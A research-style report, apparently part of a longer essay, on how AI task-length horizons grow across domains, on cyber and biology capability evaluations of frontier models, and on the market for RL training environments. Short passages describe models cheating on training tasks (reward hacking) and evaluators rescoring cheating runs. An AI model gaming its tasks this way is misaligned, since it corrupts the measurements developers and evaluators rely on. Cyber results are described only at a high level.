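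Science questions, competition mathematics and software had similar horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The computer-use measurements came from OSWorld, in which the model works from screenshots, and WebArena, in which it gets the structure of web pages as text.

OSWorld tasks require accurate clicking, and inaccurate clicks appeared in more than 75% of the failures its creators examined. The models often described a sensible plan and then missed the button. Poor clicking can't fully explain the short horizons on OSWorld, though, because horizons were also short on WebArena.

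Self-driving improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without human intervention as success at an hour-long task. If interventions happen at a constant rate, averaging one every T minutes, the chance of lasting t minutes is e^(−t/T), which equals one half when t is T × ln 2, or about 0.69T. The data came from Tesla owners, who may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR thinks Waymo, another self-driving company, is probably far ahead, so the 20-month figure describes Tesla's progress better than the domain's.

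### Lags and growth rates

A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings. If horizons in both domains double every four months, computer use will reach software's present level in about 23 months. METR also puts the lag at about two years. Software horizons will also have grown 50-fold by then, so the ratio will be unchanged.

If the lag is constant, domains therefore reach any given task length in the same order. Computer use would always get there two years after software, and people could plan for it. Claim 1, that one domain rises faster than the rest, is true only if growth rates differ. A gap between the horizons isn't enough, however large it is.

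Different growth rates can reverse the order of domains. Suppose horizons in one domain start at 100 minutes and double every six months, while those in another start at 10 minutes and double every three. The second domain catches up after about 20 months, when both horizons are around 17 hours, and leads from then on. Someone who looked only at the starting horizons would wrongly expect the first domain to reach any horizon beyond 17 hours first.

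Targeted training could also shorten one domain's lag behind another without reversing their order. If new training environments cut the doubling time for computer use from four months to two, computer use would reach software's present level in 11 months instead of 23.

### Software after 2025

Growth in time horizons on software tasks has sped up, though the size of the change depends on which tasks are used. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set with more long tasks. Horizons on the new set had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old one, which means they grew about seventeenfold per year rather than tenfold. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the oldest models.

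Horizon estimates for individual models have become very uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12.5 times the bottom, a difference equal to nearly 11 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. Cotra says that there are few very long tasks and that researchers have often guessed how long those tasks take humans.

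When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

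Progress in computer security has sped up as well. The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that horizons on its cyber tasks doubled every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. The revision raises the implied yearly growth from about threefold to about sixfold. Security overlaps with METR's software series, however, because METR's tasks include some in cybersecurity.

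METR's comparison used computer-use results up to March 2025, when the horizon was about two minutes, assuming a software horizon of about 100 minutes. The computer-use horizon would reach about an hour by November 2026 if it doubled every four months. This is a projection, and METR warned that it had too few domains with short horizons to know whether those domains would catch up or stall.

### Tasks inside AI companies

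A benchmark might overstate what models can do at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often OpenAI's agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The horizon formula can turn these percentages into a rough trend. If we treat the shorter tasks as three hours long and the longer ones as six, the 50% horizon rose from a little under an hour in March to about two and a third hours in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, close to the rates on benchmarks. But β also fell, from about 0.7 to 0.46, because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks. The 80% horizon therefore rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. Both 80% estimates are shaky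 because they extend the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data.

They do fit an argument by the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than his OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than his Google figure.

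Part of this gap probably comes from whose time the researchers measured. METR's timings come from people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer on some of METR's own programming work than the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates reflect the speed of its own experienced researchers, adjusting for this difference could reduce the 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolated from a general capability index, so extrapolation error could explain some of the remaining gap.

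Even so, a long benchmark horizon is poor evidence that a model can do a company's everyday work unsupervised. The 80% figures are more useful to someone who needs reliable results, and they may be growing more slowly.

### Errors that change the level or the trend

Most errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect horizons more than doubling times. If every task took people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would be halved, but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty in these estimates, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.

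An error that differs between short and long tasks can distort the trend too. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. SWE-bench Verified may contain a similar error. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about 70 days from it, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. The SWE-bench times are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code, and they may be too short, especially for the easier tasks. That would make weak models' horizons too low and later progress look too fast.

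A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same amount of difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer use has a similar flat stretch, a model's time horizon there could jump from a few minutes to half an hour without much improvement in the model. Fithian studied METR's software tasks, so the flat stretch may occur at different task lengths in other domains, or not at all.

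Because METR has few long tasks, a handful of results can also move its estimate. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for models at the time, mainly security challenges and machine-learning work. AI companies already train on both kinds, so the article argues that METR's trend is unlikely to generalise to other work. A company could raise its models' measured horizon by buying more such tasks for training, even if it didn't care about METR's chart.

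Evaluators also have to choose how to score cheating. METR checks suspicious runs by hand and rescores them where necessary. It reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring cheating.

### Where longer tasks are not harder

The slope β is also a rough test of whether tasks get harder for a model in the order people would expect. A model with a high β masters short tasks well before long ones. When β is near zero, how long a task takes a person is almost no help in predicting whether the model can do it.

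METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the models had a β below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length reduced the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28. Video questions failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. This may show little about the model, because METR used the video's length as the time a person would need, and a person can skip to the relevant part.

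On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, o1's success was not significantly related to a job's price, which surprised METR. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the best models did nearly as well on questions that took experts a long time as on quick ones. METR suggests that human time best predicts how hard a task is for a model when longer tasks require more steps, all of which have to succeed.

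These exclusions make sense for estimating horizons, but they remove the domains where human time is a poor guide to difficulty, so the remaining domains can't show how often abilities arrive out of order. Even in software, a horizon averages over uneven performance. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A model with an even chance on every task could have a similar average, but the practical risks would be different, because GPT-5 could be completely reliable at a dangerous task near its horizon.

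### Whether checkable domains grow faster

The table puts the estimated doubling times together. They come from different periods and methods, so small differences between them mean little.

| Domain | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 |
| METR's software tasks, larger set | 89 days | Since 2024 |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 70 days | Late 2023 to 2024 |
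| Competition mathematics | About 3 months | Up to 2025 |
| Computer use | Similar to software | Up to March 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks | 8 months, then 4.7 | Successive estimates |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success | About 5 months | March to October 2026 |
| Tesla self-driving | About 20 months | Up to 2025 |

The table gives only weak support to the idea that training on checkable tasks speeds up progress in a domain. Task length grew more than six times as fast in competition mathematics, where problems have answer keys and are very easy to repeat, as in Tesla's self-driving. But Tesla's system is not a general language model, and a different company built it with different data. Computer use is a better comparison because the same kinds of model do it. It is harder to train, since developers need a resettable copy of each application, yet its task length grew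 at about the same rate as software's.

Software horizons also began growing faster as companies expanded reinforcement learning, which suggests a connection. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets, presumably because companies can't keep multiplying that share. But the gains from more training have been gradual. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that large increases in reinforcement learning had produced no very large jumps. The doubling time for horizons had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to 135.

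Kwa and colleagues found some evidence against a difference in growth rates. They rated their longer tasks for 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones. However, every task had an automatic score, so even the messy ones were fairly easy to check.

The benchmarks METR compared have the same limitation. METR warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes performance on them easy to improve through reinforcement learning. Developers may also create benchmarks for domains that are about to improve. A collection of benchmarks will therefore contain few domains where training is difficult, which are needed to test whether task length grows faster in checkable domains.

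The same problem affects estimates of overall AI progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on its own index of benchmarks. METR cautioned that the index measures easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

METR's November update includes work that is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that performance is low, but growth could still be fast, because a model that improved from hopeless to merely bad at designing evaluations would score zero both times. OpenAI's figures suggest that models don't always do well at tasks that are easy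 to check. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, although code is usually easier to test than judgement. The tasks may have differed in length, so this comparison is not conclusive.

A better comparison would use pairs of tasks that take the same people about the same time, one that a program can score and one that experts have to mark. Evaluators would keep the tasks private and give them to successive models from one developer. If time horizons doubled faster on the automatically scored tasks, the reason would still be unclear. Models might improve faster on them because developers train on such tasks, or because tasks with clear answers suit models regardless of that training.

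Leaving one checkable domain out of training, as suggested earlier, would separate these explanations. If horizons in the omitted domain grew as fast as in the others, practice in that domain would not be the cause. The experiment would need time and many tasks. Horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, while those that double every six months grow fourfold. That twofold difference would be very hard to detect with estimates as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

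## Cyber and biology compared

A program can score attacks on computers fairly easily, while much of biology needs a laboratory to test results. AI companies have set danger thresholds in both domains and test their models against them. The two domains are therefore useful case studies of which abilities arrive first and how much warning they give of later ones.

### Cybersecurity in 2026

OpenAI places a model at High in cybersecurity if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale attacks. The model could do this by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting serious flaws automatically. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was still below High, but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High less than three months later.

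| Date | Model | Event |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | First OpenAI model treated as High |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | First general-purpose OpenAI model with safeguards for High |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Finishes a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finishes the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts |
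| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | First OpenAI model at Critical, the level above High |

OpenAI's first High classification in cybersecurity was a precaution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached High, but had no definitive evidence that it had. The following month, OpenAI extended the safeguards to a general-purpose model. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), about seven months after the first High classification, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

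In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute doesn't conclude that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

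In May, the institute reported that the newer version had also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. The two results don't measure a month of progress, although Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, presents this as a gain made within a month of the launch. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic had already given the stronger version to its partners on 7 April, and some early tests used an older internal version. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could also be chance.

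### What the developers say about training

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". Its security scores did not rise much more than its other scores, which is evidence against that training having caused a capability spike.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag security challenges | 67.4% | 77.6% |
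| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer through its screen) | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 56.4% | 56.8% |

The tests left different amounts of room for improvement, so this comparison uses failure rates. GPT-5.3-Codex failed about 31% less often than its predecessor on the security challenges, 37% less often on command-line work and 43% less often on computer use. On office tasks from 44 occupations, it only matched GPT-5.2.

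In the system card, published the same day, OpenAI reports no material change on professional-level security challenges. A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. The announcement and the system card would be consistent if the new model had become more reliable at challenges that the old one could already solve occasionally, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. But OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how it calculated its figure.

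Anthropic gives a different account of Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable" at security work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* quotes the researchers as saying that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" it for these abilities. The researchers attribute the abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also make the model better at repairing flaws.

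The word "explicitly" leaves some room for doubt, because ordinary programming practice can include finding and repairing security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's training only in broad terms, so outsiders can't tell how many of the practice tasks resembled security work.

If both companies' accounts are right, the larger of the two advances didn't need targeted training. On CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks from the security company Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex completed none, while Mythos Preview later completed 29.2% of its attempts. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's training was ineffective. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of an earlier coding model, had already linked general progress to gains in more specific abilities.

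### Which security skills came first

Models improved at the easier security skills before they could complete whole attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes GPT-5.3-Codex as strong on well-defined tasks but weak at long-term planning and at adapting to changing scenarios. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts at Irregular's network challenges and 72% of attempts at challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws, but it completed no multi-stage attack.

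Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report a similar order in finer detail. ExploitBench, one of the tests they describe, starts with 41 known flaws and divides the work of building a full attack from a flaw into 16 abilities at five levels. A program checks each ability. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only those since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress on the middle levels. Mythos Preview reached the top level for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model reached it for any flaw under the same conditions.

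Models also seem to have become good at finding flaws before they could exploit them reliably. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners, 21 organisations reported serious flaws in much greater numbers than usual, and the May total was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI considers the improvement in exploiting flaws much clearer than the improvement in finding them.

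These results count against claim 3, that a model can pass a threshold while still failing a component skill when it is tested alone. The component skills appeared before the complete attacks did. The results don't support claim 2 either, because programming and computer use, which are closely related to security work, were also improving.

### How much warning the earlier skills gave

How much warning evaluators had depended on which skill they tracked. No model could solve the AI Security Institute's expert-level security challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of them a year later. An evaluator who treated the first successes on these challenges as a warning would have had several months to prepare.

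The last stage moved faster. Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same test. Cheng and Lucas's group write that even the strongest models of February 2026 could barely do this kind of work with most defences switched off. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, so people outside the company had about two months between the first weak signs and the much stronger model. Anthropic staff had been using an early version for most of that time, since 24 February.

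The 32-step attack shows why complete successes are a poor early warning. No model before Mythos Preview completed the attack, even though the number of completed steps had already risen substantially. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averages 16 steps would finish about 22% of the time, and one that averages 22 steps would finish about 46% of the time. The actual figures were zero for Claude Opus 4.6 and 30% for Mythos Preview. A few steps may be much harder than the rest, although ten attempts per model are too few to settle this.

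OpenAI's own warning tests were less informative about the last step, from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex. They cover three skills that OpenAI found in every severe past incident it analysed: discovering advanced ways to exploit flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency. On that test, it scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance.

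The change was larger in OpenAI's simulated networks, where the share of scenarios that the model completed at least once rose from 53% to 80%. But there were only 15 scenarios, so the increase was from eight to 12. The earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had completed nine, so the recent trend looks less steady when that model is included.

### A narrow rise or general progress

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

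Mythos Preview was ahead of trend in general ability as well. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to its own collection of tests and later placed the model 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. We can't subtract one lead from the other because the two indexes use different tests and trends. But five months is well within the uncertainty around the security figure, so these results give little reason to think that security improved separately from everything else.

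Anthropic says few existing tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview accurately, and a different reasonable selection could make its general lead look larger or smaller. Much of the security lead comes from new tests of exploiting flaws, on which earlier models scored very low. An index built mainly from tests of finding flaws might show a smaller lead.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, took the opposite view. In a comment quoted by thezvi in *Claude Mythos #3*, he wrote that Mythos Preview was "tuned to particular things" and no better at biology than its predecessor. He is right that the improvement was uneven, but the biology results don't support his second claim. Mythos Preview beat Claude Opus 4.6 on most of Anthropic's biology tests, though usually by modest amounts, and did worse on one about evading the checks that companies make on DNA orders.

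GPT-5.3-Codex fits his description better. It scored close to GPT-5.2-Codex in biology and slightly lower on diagnosing problems in OpenAI's own research. Its gains were mostly in security, command-line work and computer use, which all require sustained work with tools over many steps.

### What a computer can check in biology

Some biological work is nearly as easy to score as programming. If researchers have measured how well a set of sequences performs, a program can withhold some of those results and check a model's predictions against them. Other work can be graded with an answer key or a marking scheme. But only a laboratory experiment can show whether cells grow or a procedure works.

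| Work | How to check it | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting and improving the function of RNA sequences | A program compares the answer with known values | Top quarter of human specialists |
| Answering virology questions that include images | An answer key | 57.4%, against 22.1% for experts |
| Writing a full laboratory protocol | A detailed marking scheme | 4.0 critical failures on average when working alone |
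| Carrying out the protocol | A laboratory experiment | Not part of Anthropic's assessment |

The sequence task came from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies, and used unpublished data. Dyno had given the same task to 57 specialists since 2018. Mythos Preview's average was above the 75th percentile of their scores for designing sequences and above the 90th percentile for predicting how well sequences work, but it didn't beat the best person at either.

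Writing protocols went less well. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise to write a complete procedure for a difficult task that other scientists had already published. Reviewers checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 of these mistakes, and those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The groups had only 10 and 12 people. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the Opus 4.6 group, but the earlier group had an extra day.

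As with the 32-step attack, the absence of complete successes can hide progress. If mistakes were equally likely at all 18 points and independent of one another, an average of 6.6 mistakes would give a flawless protocol about once in 3,700 attempts, and an average of 4.3 about once in 140. Anthropic would consider an average below 1.8 notable, and at exactly 1.8 about 15% of protocols would be flawless. These figures are rough because real mistakes probably cluster. Even a flawless protocol would be only a set of instructions, and Anthropic stresses that the procedure is hard for experts to carry out.

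### The laboratory trial

Researchers tested the last step directly in a randomised trial with 153 novices. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 while they attempted a series of biological procedures, and the others had only the internet. The main outcome was completing a linked set of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it managed to do.

The two groups were about the same size, so those percentages represent only four and five people. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. The trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish the work, but it was too small to reliably detect even a near doubling of their success rate. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

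That pattern could mean that AI helps with single steps before the whole procedure, as happened in cybersecurity, or it could be chance. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public, so the result is little evidence of whether the improvements on Anthropic's written tests would help someone doing laboratory work.

### Findings on chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups create new weapons with effects far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

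Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, but applied the matching safeguards anyway. More than a dozen experts tried to use the model for dangerous biological work and rated its help on a scale from zero to four. The median rating was two, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a four. Anthropic treats a median of two as a meaningful sign of ability at the CB-1 level.

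Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2. Ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and graders found no plan that was both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed. The experts said the model summarised research across fields very well but tended to suggest needlessly complicated methods, sounded equally confident about guesses and established facts, and rarely challenged a bad idea. In June, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the model's successor, Mythos 5, but said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups.

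These conclusions depend partly on how Anthropic interprets its thresholds. It acknowledges that Mythos Preview and many other models already give such groups "significant help" in the literal sense, by making them more productive. It therefore looks for help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert.

OpenAI treated its GPT-5 models as High in biology before any of its models reached High in cybersecurity. All the models in its February comparison beat the typical expert on SecureBio's virology questions but scored below the median expert at correcting published protocols.

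### Why the domains might differ

| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Checking success | A program can usually tell at once on a practice system | A program can score predictions and known answers, but procedures need experiments |
| Cost of repetition | Low, because developers can copy and reset the target | Low on a computer, but high in a laboratory |
| Overlap with commercial coding | Large | Mostly limited to data analysis and software |
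| Observed order | Isolated challenges, then partial attacks, then complete ones | Knowledge and sequence design ahead of complete protocols |

Reinforcement learning theory suggests that the difference comes from how easily work can be checked and repeated. Models can practise security work thousands of times, and within biology Mythos Preview came closest to leading specialists on a task that a program can score. The weaknesses experts noticed were in judgement, which is harder to score. Outside testers found similar weaknesses when the model did AI research, including poor judgement about its own ideas and overconfident conclusions. Whether work has clear answers or requires judgement may therefore matter more than whether it is in computing or biology.

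Commercial demand is another possible explanation for the difference between cyber and biology. Companies would improve programming and long computer tasks even if nobody wanted a model that could attack networks, and Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview's security skills followed from those improvements. If so, security advanced quickly because it uses many of the skills that companies already had a commercial reason to improve. Biology uses fewer of them, especially in laboratory work.

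Developers have also treated the two domains differently. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find software flaws, partly to help defenders, but removed hazardous biology from the pretraining data of gpt-oss. Such choices could produce a gap in ability between the domains even if both were equally easy to train.

Some of the gap may come from the tests themselves. In the simulated attacks the model does the work, while in the laboratory trial it advises a novice who still has to handle the equipment, so even excellent advice might not produce many successes. The strongest security results also come from 2026 models, while the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published around that time, no model could complete the simulated networks without help, so cybersecurity results would also have looked fairly reassuring then.

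Two cases aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because nearly all of them predict faster progress in cybersecurity. A model's good result on Dyno's sequence task, which belongs to biology, is consistent with the explanation based on checking, because a program can score the task. But the result could also come from practice at programming, because the model does the task by analysing data and writing machine-learning software.

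## Spending on training environments as an advance signal

If models improved quickly at security because companies had a commercial reason to train the underlying skills, company spending might show which domain will improve next. A developer has to buy or build training environments before it can train a model on them, so spending should rise before test scores do. Outsiders can use this signal only if they see the spending in time and can tell which domain it is for.

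### Who builds environments and what they sell

Some startups build only training environments. Data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, which used to supply mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too, and the largest AI developers also have their own teams building them. The market has few big suppliers and few big customers. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports in *The $500M Side Door* that about 91% of Mercor's $614 million gross revenue in the first half of 2026 came from a handful of AI developers.

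Another newsletter, ChinaTalk, describes what a vendor might sell to a developer that wants its model to make better slides. The vendor builds a working copy of PowerPoint, then hires consultants and designers to write a marking scheme and look for faults in the copy. For coding, vendors spend heavily on companies' code repositories, because a project's history contains its bugs and the engineers' fixes, which vendors can turn into tasks like the DeepChem one. Dagher says developers train a model, find out what it still can't do, and order more tasks to fill the gap.

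The people Barber and Denain interviewed by early 2026 saw demand for training environments shifting. One thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. Coding tasks were moving from isolated repairs towards an engineer's whole job, including use of the issue tracker and the editor. One founder expected demand for office work tasks to "explode this year", because developers look for work that is both valuable and easy to measure.

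### Cheating and broken tasks

The main quality problem is cheating, which the industry calls reward hacking. Builders rarely prevent it on the first try. One founder told Barber and Denain that preventing it takes many rounds of checking, although models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year.

Environments can also be faulty. A researcher complained that many vendors use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. Even widely used tasks have faults. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu about the boom in AI data companies, reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found material faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. Training on faulty tasks can make a model worse, and the developer may have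 to discard the run.

Fraud adds to the waste. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), on the hidden side of the same trade, describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5% of the delivery was careful work, and the rest was padding. Buyers have responded by testing whether each supplier's data improves a model and blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't. A large purchase is therefore weak evidence of a coming gain unless the buyer has tested what it bought.

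### What it costs to aim at one domain

Barber and Denain collected these prices from their interviews, except for the website price, which comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
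| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 tasks in one domain, somewhat more than the 7,249 in the bug-fixing experiment. Writing them would cost $2 million to $20 million. Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, which adds $24 million. The total is $26 million to $44 million. If the tasks need copies of office software and each copy supports 200 tasks, the developer also needs 50 copies, which would cost $1 million at the website price or $15 million at the Slack price.

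Computing costs more than writing the task, even when the task costs $2,000 to write. Saving money on tasks is therefore risky, since a bad $200 task can waste $2,400 of computing.

These are small sums for a leading developer. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and $44 million is about a third of 1% of that. A company of this size could target several domains without visibly changing its total spending. A well-funded startup or a government agency could probably afford one domain if it had a strong model to start from.

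At these prices, a smaller group could buy about 230 to 380 tasks for $1 million. That is close to the 264 security challenges in OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment, where targeted training achieved little. But a low budget doesn't rule out a narrow skill, because computing costs depend heavily on the size of the model and the number of attempts. The small model that learned to take over Linux computers cost only about $121 to train.

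Chinese prices give another rough comparison. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of a user's behavior in an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a full record of someone doing a job. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan, or $1.4 million to $4.3 million at seven yuan to the dollar. These records don't necessarily include a way to score a model's attempts, so they aren't equivalent to finished training tasks.

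### How much developers spend

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This is the best-known figure, and many later articles repeat it. The spending was only discussed, so the company may have spent much less or much more.

Wing VC, an investor, gave a far lower estimate in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (January 2026). It put Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, under contracts signed in 2025, and expected that to grow three to five times into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would reach only $450 million. But the estimate covers vendors that focus on coding and computer use, which leaves out Anthropic's own teams and possibly the general data companies, so both figures could be right.

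Computing costs provide a check on the larger figure, $1 billion. At $2,000 per task, it buys 500,000 tasks, and training on them would take about $1.2 billion of computing by Mechanize's estimate. At $200 per task, it buys 5 million tasks, which would need $12 billion of computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of computing for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, or about $12 billion a year. Training on the $200 tasks would therefore use nearly all of that computing. A $1 billion budget is plausible only if it pays for expensive tasks, elaborate software copies or exclusive rights.

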